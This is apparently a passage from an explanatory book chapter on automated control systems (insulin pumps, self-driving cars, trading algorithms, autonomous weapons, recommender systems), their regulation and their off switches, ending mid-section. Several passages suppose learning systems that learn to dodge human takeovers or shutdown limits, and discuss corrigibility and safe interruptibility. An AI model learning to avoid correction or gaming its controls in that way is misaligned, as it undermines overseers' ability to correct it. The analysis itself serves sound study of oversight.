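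In a six-month randomised trial with 168 participants, Control-IQ increased the share of time people's blood glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL by 11 percentage points, compared with a pump and sensor without this automation. Breton and Kovatchev, whose university developed the algorithm, then studied 9,010 people who used it for a year in ordinary life. Their median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%, an increase of about 2.4 hours a day. This study had no control group, and nearly all the participants had already used a simpler automatic feature on the same pump, so the trial is better evidence that Control-IQ caused the improvement.

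### The FDA's special controls

The FDA put Control-IQ in a new category of moderate-risk device, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". Such a controller calculates drug doses from inputs such as glucose and commands a connected pump to deliver them. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists the special controls, which later products in the category must also meet. The main ones require:

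- clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the device, and a study showing that they can operate it safely
- performance standards for the sensors and pumps that connect to it, which must normally belong to types the FDA has already cleared for this purpose
- secure connections, and safe operation when incoming data fall outside the expected range
- proof that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns
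- a stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections
- a training plan, and labels that name compatible drugs and devices and rule out use in children unless evidence shows it is safe for them.

None of these controls explicitly requires an off switch. They focus on keeping treatment safe when part of the system fails, which is the right priority because someone with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. The pump returns to the rates the patient has programmed when the patient turns Control-IQ off, and does so automatically after 20 minutes without sensor data.

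### How an automated car chooses a path

Before 2020, the automation in ordinary cars consisted mostly of controllers that kept a set speed, a distance from the car in front, or a position in the lane. They worked much like the controller in a pump. Companies were also testing cars that could drive whole journeys, using a cycle that repeats several times a second:

1. *Perceive:* the software uses cameras, radar and often laser sensors to locate the car and identify what is around it.
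2. *Predict:* it estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds.
3. *Plan:* it generates possible paths, scores each one, and picks the best.
4. *Actuate:* feedback controllers turn the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Many planners score paths with a cost function, a formula that adds up everything undesirable about a path. Here is a very simple one:

cost = 10,000p + 2a + d

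In this formula, p is the predicted chance of a collision, a is the strongest acceleration or braking in metres per second squared, and d is the delay in seconds. Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist, and the software makes these (invented) predictions:

| Path | p | a | d | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past in the same lane | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 11 |
| Change lanes and pass | 0.01% | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |
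| Slow down and follow | 0.005% | 1 | 10 | 12.5 |

The planner changes lanes. If another car then appears in the next lane and raises the collision risk there to 0.2%, the penalty for changing lanes is 24, so the planner squeezes past the cyclist. This is a bad choice caused by the weights. If the engineers double the weight on collisions to 20,000, the penalty is 21 for squeezing past and 13 for following, so the car stays behind the cyclist. Real planners often also have hard limits, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, that rule out some paths whatever their penalty.

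A good cost function can't make up for bad predictions. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not recognise that she was crossing. The safety driver could have braked but was looking at a phone.

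### Rules that kept a driver in charge

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. In 2014, Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed an amendment to make clear that automated functions could satisfy this requirement. The amendment took effect in March 2016 as Article 8(5bis). The English text appears in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series.

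Under Article 8(5bis) of the treaty, a system complies if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles, chiefly those of the United Nations (UN), or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The second option was a practical compromise that let new functions reach the road before regulators had agreed on how to test them, but it relied on drivers to notice when something was going wrong.

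Germany's law of June 2017 went further by letting drivers turn their attention away from the road while the system drove. The system had to comply with traffic law and let the driver override or deactivate it at any time. It also had to detect when the driver needed to take over and give enough warning. Drivers had to remain ready to take over when the system prompted them, or when it was obvious that they should. The car had to record whether the driver or the system was in control, which matters for deciding who is liable after a crash.

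For several years, nobody could buy the kind of car this law covered. Audi had developed a traffic-jam system for its 2017 A8 but never activated it. Mercedes-Benz got the first international approval for such a system in December 2021.

Nevada adopted the first US law on testing autonomous vehicles in 2011, according to the Library of Congress's *Brazil*, a survey of several countries in the Americas. California followed in 2012. Its testing rules, in force from September 2014, required a trained driver in the driver's seat who could take over immediately. From April 2018, companies could also apply to test without anyone in that seat if a remote operator had a communication link to the car.

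California also made companies report every "disengagement" each year, meaning a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. For 2019, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in about 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,200 miles. A year earlier, Apple had reported almost one per mile, but it trained its drivers to take over early. The figures are a poor guide to which company's cars were safer, because companies drove on different roads and had different standards for when to take over. Publishing them could also give companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers.

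### From Article 34bis to driverless cars

Under Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention, in force since July 2022, the requirement for a human driver counts as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on its operation. This applies only in the country whose rules the vehicle meets. FCDO's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), which the British foreign ministry presented to Parliament, reproduces the wording.

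Unlike Article 8(5bis), the new article doesn't mention overriding the system or switching it off, so national law must cover this. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must relay the order to its fleet within two minutes.

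UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in June 2020, set the first international standard for cars that drive themselves in a lane. At first it covered speeds of up to 60 km/h on motorways, and in January 2023 the limit rose to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself. UN regulators scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would cover all automated driving systems, including those with no driver. The draft would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and to monitor vehicles once they are on the road.

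Stopping can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

### Why an off switch isn't corrigibility

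A stop control works whatever the program does. The planner in a car selects paths and speeds, and the controller in an insulin pump selects doses. Neither can select an action that disables the brake pedal or hides the menu that turns automation off, so the incentives in the shutdown model don't arise.

The MiniMed 670G shows how little such a program does to stay on. Breton and Kovatchev cite a study of 92 children and young adults at one American clinic, whose time in automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% by the sixth. Of the 92, 28 stopped using it. The controller had the same target throughout, and it did not adjust its doses to keep users in automatic mode. The 670G had no way to prevent being turned off, unlike a corrigible agent, which could prevent it but would accept it.

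Under UN Regulation No. 157, a driver can normally override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, but the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. A car could therefore block its driver's correction, which looks more like resistance. It would do so because its designers programmed that response to a predicted crash, not because it had calculated that a takeover would stop it from completing its journey. The exception can still be dangerous if the software's prediction is wrong.

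A controller can also be very hard to override even if it has no goal of resisting. Boeing's 737 MAX had a trim system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could activate again five seconds after they stopped. On the first flight, the crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. The second crew cut power to the trim motor, as Boeing advised, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel to raise the nose. MCAS had no representation of the pilots or their attempts to correct it. It repeated a fixed response to a bad reading, and Boeing had made that response too powerful and too hard to stop.

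### The four questions for pumps and cars

Both kinds of system act without a person making each decision. The 670G insulin pump adjusts basal insulin by itself, although the patient still doses for meals. Control-IQ also gives correction doses. An automated car steers and brakes by itself, even with a safety driver behind the wheel.

The 670G has a target but doesn't choose its outputs for their effects in the sense of the *Discovering Agents* test. If someone filled the pump with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, the controller would respond to the rising readings by delivering more of it, just as a thermostat would keep cooling a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Control-IQ comes closer to passing the test because it forecasts glucose and calculates a correction for its expected effect. But it applies fixed rules to the forecast, and its model would also be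 wrong about glucagon. A predictive controller that compared many possible doses would come closer than Control-IQ.

Of the systems covered so far, the planner in an automated car is the closest to an agent. Like a chess program, it chooses actions for their predicted results. If a lane change would now lead to a collision, it picks another path. But it adapts only to changes that its model can represent. If a mechanic reversed the steering, a planner with a fixed model of the car would keep steering left to go left, even though the car would then go right. For practical purposes, the planner is an agent that has a narrow goal and plans a few seconds ahead.

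Some insulin pumps adapt in use. The MiniMed 780G, a successor to the 670G, sets its basal rates largely from the patient's insulin needs over the previous 5 to 7 days, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*. Those needs partly reflect the pump's own earlier doses, so this is a limited form of learning from effects. But the pump updates a few settings by a fixed procedure and doesn't try different strategies to see which works best.

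Viroonluecha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train insulin controllers on simulated patients, and found that these controllers outperformed a PID controller. If such a controller kept learning in use, and patients often took over after large doses, it could learn to give smaller doses than they needed, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors.

Automated cars generally run locked software, which engineers retrain on data from the fleet and then update. Disengagements are useful training data because they show where the software went wrong. But if a company simply rewarded its planner for avoiding disengagements, the car could learn to stay away from places where safety drivers tend to intervene, without driving any better.

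None of these systems can both model and influence whether people override or replace it. An automated vehicle's planning software predicts how cyclists and other cars will move, but it typically has no variable for whether the safety driver will take over or the manufacturer will replace the software. An insulin pump's controller may record that it is in manual mode, but it cannot predict or prevent the patient's decision to switch modes.

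## Trading algorithms and autonomous weapons

Share-trading software and weapons that select their own targets can act faster than a person can approve each step, so the pre-2020 rules for both relied on limits that people set in advance and on ways to stop the machine. For example, EU law uses the term "kill functionality" for a trading firm's ability to cancel all its outstanding orders.

### How an execution algorithm sells shares

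An execution algorithm carries out a trade that a person or another program has already decided to make. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares within five hours. If it sells them all immediately, it will use up the best offers from buyers and push the price down. If it sells slowly, each sale moves the price less, but the price could fall for other reasons while the fund waits.

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, put this trade-off into a formula. The best schedule is the one that minimises

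E + λV

Here E is the expected cost of the sale, compared with selling every share at the starting price. V is the variance of that cost, and λ measures how much the seller dislikes risk.

Some of a sale's effect on the price is permanent and some is temporary, affecting only the shares sold in that period. With only temporary effects and one sale an hour, the two parts of the formula are:

E = η(n₁² + n₂² + … + n₅²)

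V = σ²(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₅²)

In the first hour the fund sells n₁ shares and has x₁ left, and so on. Suppose that selling 10,000 shares in an hour lowers the price of those shares by 1 cent (η = 0.000001), that the price typically moves by 25 cents an hour (σ = 0.25), and that λ is 0.000004. Three possible schedules compare as follows:

| | Everything in hour 1 | Equal sales | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
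| Hour 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 39,775 |
| Hour 2 | 0 | 20,000 | 24,718 |
| Hour 3 | 0 | 20,000 | 15,842 |
| Hour 4 | 0 | 20,000 | 10,925 |
| Hour 5 | 0 | 20,000 | 8,740 |
| Expected cost (E) | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,640 |
| Typical deviation (√V) | $0 | $27,400 | $18,300 |
| E + λV | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,980 |

The best schedule costs $640 more on average than selling equal amounts, but it reduces the typical deviation by a third. A fund that didn't mind risk at all would set λ to zero and sell equal amounts.

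The general solution, which Hendricks and Wilcox (2014), in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution*, reproduce, gives the number of shares left at time t:

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

X is the original holding, T is the time allowed, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The constant κ, about 0.495 in the example, is larger when the price is more volatile or the seller is more averse to risk, and smaller when sales move the price more. When κ is larger, the seller sells faster at the start.

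The algorithm can calculate the whole schedule before trading begins because, under the model's assumptions, past price changes don't help predict future ones, so new prices give no reason to change the plan. Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that real markets can change unexpectedly, and recommend watching for this and reacting quickly.

### Reinforcement learning before 2020

Reinforcement learning can build some of that reaction into the program. In 2006 Yuriy Nevmyvaka, Yi Feng and Michael Kearns published the first documented large-scale use of reinforcement learning in trade execution, according to Hendricks and Wilcox. Their program set a new price for its remaining shares in each period, and improved execution by 50% or more over simple strategies such as placing one order and leaving it.

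Hendricks and Wilcox kept the Almgren-Chriss schedule but trained a program to sell more or less than the scheduled amount. It based each choice on the time and shares remaining, the volume on offer, and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). In tests on South African shares, the program reduced trading costs by up to 10.3% on average.

Banks also used the technique. In 2017 the *Financial Times* reported that JPMorgan was executing share trades in Europe with LOXM, a program that had learned from billions of real and simulated past trades. But the two incidents that most influenced the debate about trading rules involved much simpler software.

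### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) values them at over $4 billion. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

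High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began selling to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold more (CNNMoney (2010)). For example, if traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, even if nobody new wants to buy.

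Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the official summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The Dow Jones index lost more than 600 points in 15 minutes but recovered to finish the day down 347 (Los Angeles Times, 2010). At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's own software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers then returned, and the price began to rise.

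The program wasn't the only cause. Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said there was no single culprit and pointed out that sellers were already struggling to find buyers. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Even so, a volume target with no price limit was a bad design. The Almgren-Chriss formula would at least have counted the falling price as a cost, if given a realistic estimate of how far the sales would move the market.

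### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault on 1 August 2012. Its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, still contained a function that Knight no longer used. A 2005 code change had left this function unable to detect when it had filled an order.

In late July 2012, staff at Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme but missed one server. When the market opened, orders for the programme activated an old function on that server. The Securities and Exchange Commission's penalty announcement (SEC, 2013) reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212. Knight traded 397 million shares and was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks (Courthouse News)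 and large short positions in others.

An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight kept trading while its staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

### The market access rule

The SEC proposed its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010 and adopted it that November, after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

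The rule was in force when Knight's router failed. Knight had capital limits, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that its risk-monitoring tool wasn't linked to order entry, so exceeding a limit didn't stop the orders. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. The trading loss was far larger than the penalty and gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their own controls.

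### MiFID II and the kill functionality

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, dates from 2014 and has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, such as their timing, price or quantity. According to Regulation Tomorrow, this can include trades in which a human intervenes, but not software that only chooses where to send an order. The definition covers both a program that sells a fixed percentage of volume and one that uses reinforcement learning.

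The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). They came too late for Knight and wouldn't have applied to its American business, but its failure is a useful test of them:

| Stage | Requirement | Possible effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Before a change | Tests away from live systems, and a review of every material change | A reviewer might have noticed the missed server |
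| Before deployment | Limits on orders, positions, instruments and trading venues | A position limit could have stopped most of the buying |
| Each order | Automatic blocks on extreme prices, values and sizes, and a limit on messages | The message limit could have stopped a flood of ordinary-sized orders |
| Repeated executions | Automatic shutdown after a set number, until a designated person restarts the system | A limit of 10,000 orders would have taken about 7 seconds to reach |
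| Live monitoring | Alerts within five seconds | The router would already have sent about 7,400 orders |
| Emergency | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders | Knight would still have owned the shares it had bought |

The automatic limits would probably have helped most, because even an attentive trader would need time to understand an alert. Firms must also test their systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Algorithms that only suggest trades for a person to place are exempt from most of the testing rules.

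Article 12 requires a firm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it withdraw all its unexecuted orders from every trading venue, or only some of them. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. Cancelling orders doesn't prevent a faulty algorithm from sending new ones, so the regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

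A firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) whether it needed a single button to withdraw all its orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows the firm to combine switches and procedures across separate systems instead, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders immediately. This is a sensible reading, because otherwise a firm could meet the requirement with a dozen switches and nobody authorised to use them all.

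In May 2022, Citigroup's controls only partly stopped a mistaken order. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to spread the sale over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices briefly crashed. The cancellation worked, but automatic limits should have blocked the whole order first. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

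That crash also influenced ESMA's latest advice to supervisors, according to Linklaters. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) announced a briefing that includes considerations for AI because of its "extended use" in algorithmic trading. The briefing is meant to help national supervisors assess new risks and ensure that firms use the technology responsibly. It isn't binding, though CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. A trading program based on a neural network also has to meet the 2017 requirements.

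### Directive 3000.09

The US military made its rules on autonomous weapons before such weapons were common. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes them by who selects the target:

| Type | Who selects the target | Example | Special senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | Not needed |
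| Human-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but a person can step in and stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Not needed for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further human intervention | A drone that searches for tanks and attacks them | Needed |

The defensive exception covers crewed ships, vehicles and bases facing attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It excludes weapons that select humans as targets. Another exception covers non-lethal methods such as jamming equipment. Three senior officials must approve any other weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber operations.

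All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when and where to turn the weapon on, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. Operators also need an interface they can understand and clear procedures for deactivating the weapon. If a semi-autonomous armed drone loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets.

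The defensive exception fits weapons that were decades old by 2012. The Phalanx gun, in service on US Navy ships since 1980, uses radar to look for fast objects approaching the ship. Its computer checks each object's speed and course against set criteria. In automatic mode it opens fire on a threat, tracks the target and its own bullets, and adjusts its aim to bring them together. If the radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds before impact. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has an average of 5 seconds to consider each one.

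Human supervision may do little to prevent errors when a weapon acts very quickly. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. A crew trained that way can legally and physically stop an attack but is unlikely to do so, much like a clerk who confirms every refusal the computer recommends.

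It is unclear whether any weapon went through the special approval process before 2020. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no known case. In January 2023, a defence official declined to comment on individual weapons. The autonomous weapons that the directive is known to have covered were probably mostly defensive ones like Phalanx.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced the original in January 2023. It keeps the phrase about human judgment and extends the defensive exception to the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons must now stay within the commander and operator's intended geographical area as well as their time limit. Before approving a weapon for use, senior officials must check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The revision also adopts the principle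 that the military must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Breaking Defense reports that the revision imposes no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, affirming that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability can't pass to a machine. They also agreed that policymakers shouldn't anthropomorphise the technology. The principles aren't legally binding, so they added no duties to those in existing law.

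Progress since then has been slow because decisions require consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular for blocking proposals to negotiate a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by vote instead. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to separate talks in New York. A treaty from the General Assembly might be stronger, but it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join, which could include the main developers of these weapons.

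On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to continue the talks for two more years and "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they didn't commit to binding rules, and that seven countries had tried and failed to start formal negotiations. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and called the outcome another two-year delay. Their criticism is reasonable, since one country could still block the result in 2028.

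### The four questions for traders and weapons

Execution algorithms send trading orders without a person approving each one, and the Phalanx gun in automatic mode can fire without a person approving each shot. A person normally makes the larger decision to sell a holding or turn on the gun.

The Almgren-Chriss algorithm chooses a selling schedule based on its predicted effects. If it receives a higher estimate of how much sales lower the price, it spreads them more evenly. This makes it an agent in the same narrow sense as the planner in an automated car, although it stops adapting once it has fixed the schedule. Waddell & Reed's program wasn't an agent, because it would have sold 9% of the trading volume regardless of how its sales affected the price. Knight's router wasn't one either, because it repeated an instruction without checking whether the order was complete.

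The Phalanx gun corrects its aim using the results of its own fire, as an insulin pump corrects a dose using later glucose readings. If a mechanic reversed the gun's motors, the same corrections would move the bullets further from the target. Phalanx is better described as a controller with a fixed test for when to start shooting.

Programs trained by reinforcement learning are the best candidates for agents that learn in use. Hendricks and Wilcox list continual adaptation as an advantage of the method, but a bank can also train such a program on past trades and then lock it. If it kept learning, the controls could affect what it learned. For example, a program that lost money each time it triggered an automatic shutdown might learn to stay just below the limit on repeated orders. It could do this without any representation of the shutdown, like the warehouse robot that stayed indoors. (Hendricks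 and Wilcox used Q-learning, which is safely interruptible under the right conditions.)

None of these systems was known to represent the fact that people could correct it, and the rules were based on the assumption that the program wouldn't resist correction. Directive 3000.09 requires protection against tampering and against loss of control to "unauthorized parties", meaning enemies and hackers rather than the weapon's own software. The EU trading regulation likewise requires firms to limit how many people have critical access rights to their systems. It doesn't explicitly restrict the trading program's own access, and in 2017 the program had no ability to use those rights.

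## How recommender systems optimise for engagement

A recommender system picks what each user sees, and in what order, from millions of videos or posts. This task is more open-ended than that of a trading program, which usually carries out a sale that somebody has already chosen to make. In the 2010s the largest platforms built their recommender systems to maximise engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares.

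### YouTube's two stages

YouTube can't examine its whole catalogue closely every time someone opens the home page. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system that splits the work between two neural networks. The first turns the user's history into a vector and selects a few hundred videos whose vectors fit it best. The second, the ranker, estimates how long the user would watch each of these videos, and the system puts those with the highest estimates at the top.

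The ranker learns from past impressions, the occasions on which YouTube showed somebody a video. It uses a form of logistic regression, like a credit scorecard. In the ordinary version every example counts once, and the model learns the odds of a click. YouTube's engineers instead weighted each clicked impression by its watch time and gave each unclicked one a weight of one. *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, an online summary of the method, gives the odds that the model then learns:

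odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Here N is the number of impressions, k is the number of clicks, and each T is the watch time after one click. For a group of similar impressions, logistic regression fits best when the odds equal the total weight of the clicked examples divided by the total weight of the unclicked ones, so putting watch time into the weights puts it into the odds. Here are two invented videos with 1,000 impressions each:

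| | Misleading thumbnail | Accurate thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average watch time per click | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 100/900 = 0.111 | 40/960 = 0.042 |
| Weighted odds | 50/900 = 0.056 | 200/960 = 0.208 |
| True watch time per impression | 0.050 minutes | 0.200 minutes |

A ranker trained on clicks would put the misleading video first, while one trained on examples weighted by watch time would put it second. The weighted odds slightly overstate the true watch time because the formula divides by the number of unclicked impressions instead of all impressions. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through this approximation, which is accurate only when clicks are rare. If people clicked on half of all impressions, the odds would be double the true figure.

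### Facebook's points for interactions

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. According to Metz, a CNN Business reporter who drew on internal documents, the company responded in early 2018 with a new metric for the News Feed called "meaningful social interactions". The metric gave points to each kind of interaction, taking into account the relationship between the people involved.

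According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook gave a like 1 point. As of January 2018, it gave a reshare 5 points and a text comment 15 to 30, depending on length. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" counted as much as five likes.

To rank posts before anyone has reacted to them, software can multiply the points for each interaction by the predicted chance that the user will perform it. Suppose it has to order a friend's baby photo and an angry post about local politics, with these invented predictions:

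| Interaction | Points | Baby photo: chance | Baby photo: score | Political post: chance | Political post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Reshare | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Short comment | 15 | 4% | 0.60 | 0% | 0 |
| Long comment | 30 | 0% | 0 | 6% | 1.80 |
| Total | | | 1.45 | | 2.65 |

The user is six times as likely to like the photo, but the political post ranks first. By September 2020 Facebook had cut emoji reactions to between 0 and 2 points. If the photo's reactions were all hearts worth 2 and the political post's were all angry faces worth 0, with the other points unchanged, the photo would score 1.15 and the political post 2.05. The political post would still rank first. In this example, the weight on long comments affects the ranking more than the weight on anger, which got most of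 the attention in the press.

CNN Business reports that Facebook put together the first version of the metric in just over a month, and that someone at the company asked in an internal note how rigorous research could settle the weight of a like against a comment in that time. A spokeswoman replied that the metric wasn't a "sea change", and that the company had done significant research and tested various versions before launch. Tests can show how each set of weights affects users' activity, but not how many likes a comment is worth, because that depends on what the company wants its product to do.

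### Rewards that arrive later

YouTube's watch-time ranker and the points example both score recommendations by the user's immediate response. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls this approach "myopic" and notes that most practical recommenders used it. Reinforcement learning can also credit a recommendation for what the user does afterwards.

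YouTube first tried this in candidate selection. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that gives every video a probability of being recommended next. After each recommendation, the program adds up the rewards from the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, then raises the probability of recommendations that led to high totals.

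The program had to learn mostly from logs of what other recommenders had shown, which can badly skew what it learns. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10, and an old recommender that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new program recommends each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old one showed it. The best item then gets a probability of 4.5%, the same as the worst, while the two middle items get 13.6% each. The correction is to weight each example by π/β, where π is the new program's probability of recommending the item and β is the old one's. The program then learns to choose the best item every time.

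Always choosing one item is no use for a page with many slots, so a second correction multiplies each update by

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

where K is the number of draws used to fill the page. With K = 16, the multiplier is almost 16 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, but only 0.08 for one at 30%, which is almost certain to appear anyway. The program therefore stops promoting its favourite and makes room for others.

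In live tests, the π/β correction didn't significantly change how long people watched, though they viewed 0.53% more videos. Adding the page correction raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each new version became the baseline for the next test, so one can't add the gains together. The program was only one of many that suggested candidate videos, and a separate ranker ordered them.

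Ie and colleagues put reinforcement learning into the ranker itself. Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of a video that the user clicks:

Q = r + γ(p₁Q₁ + p₂Q₂ + …)

Here r is the engagement with this video, Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the long-term values of the videos on the next page the user sees, and each p is the chance that the user clicks that video. The discount γ shrinks as the gap between visits grows. Suppose one video leads to 10 minutes of watching now and 4 on the next visit, and another leads to 7 now and 9 on the next visit. If the discount is 0.9 and no watching after the next visit is counted, their values are 13.6 and 15.1. SlateQ therefore ranks the second video higher, while a ranker that counts only immediate engagement ranks the first higher.

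Valuing videos one at a time also keeps the problem small. Even a catalogue of 20 items has 1,140 possible pages of three, and a learner that treated every page as a separate action did worse in simulation and took about six times as long to train. In a three-week test on a small share of YouTube's users, SlateQ produced sessions with consistently more engagement time than the existing ranker, which used the same inputs and network structure. The live version used the Sarsa learning algorithm, which isn't safely interruptible without modification.

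Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the first exceeds the second by a large enough threshold. The program's reward rises with activity on Facebook and falls with each notification sent. A PID controller, the type used in the MiniMed 670G insulin pump, adjusts the threshold to keep the mix of send and drop decisions close to the previous system's. The program at first did no better than that system, but overtook it as it retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. Horizon's reported uses also included video streaming, but not ranking the News Feed.

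### When changing the user pays

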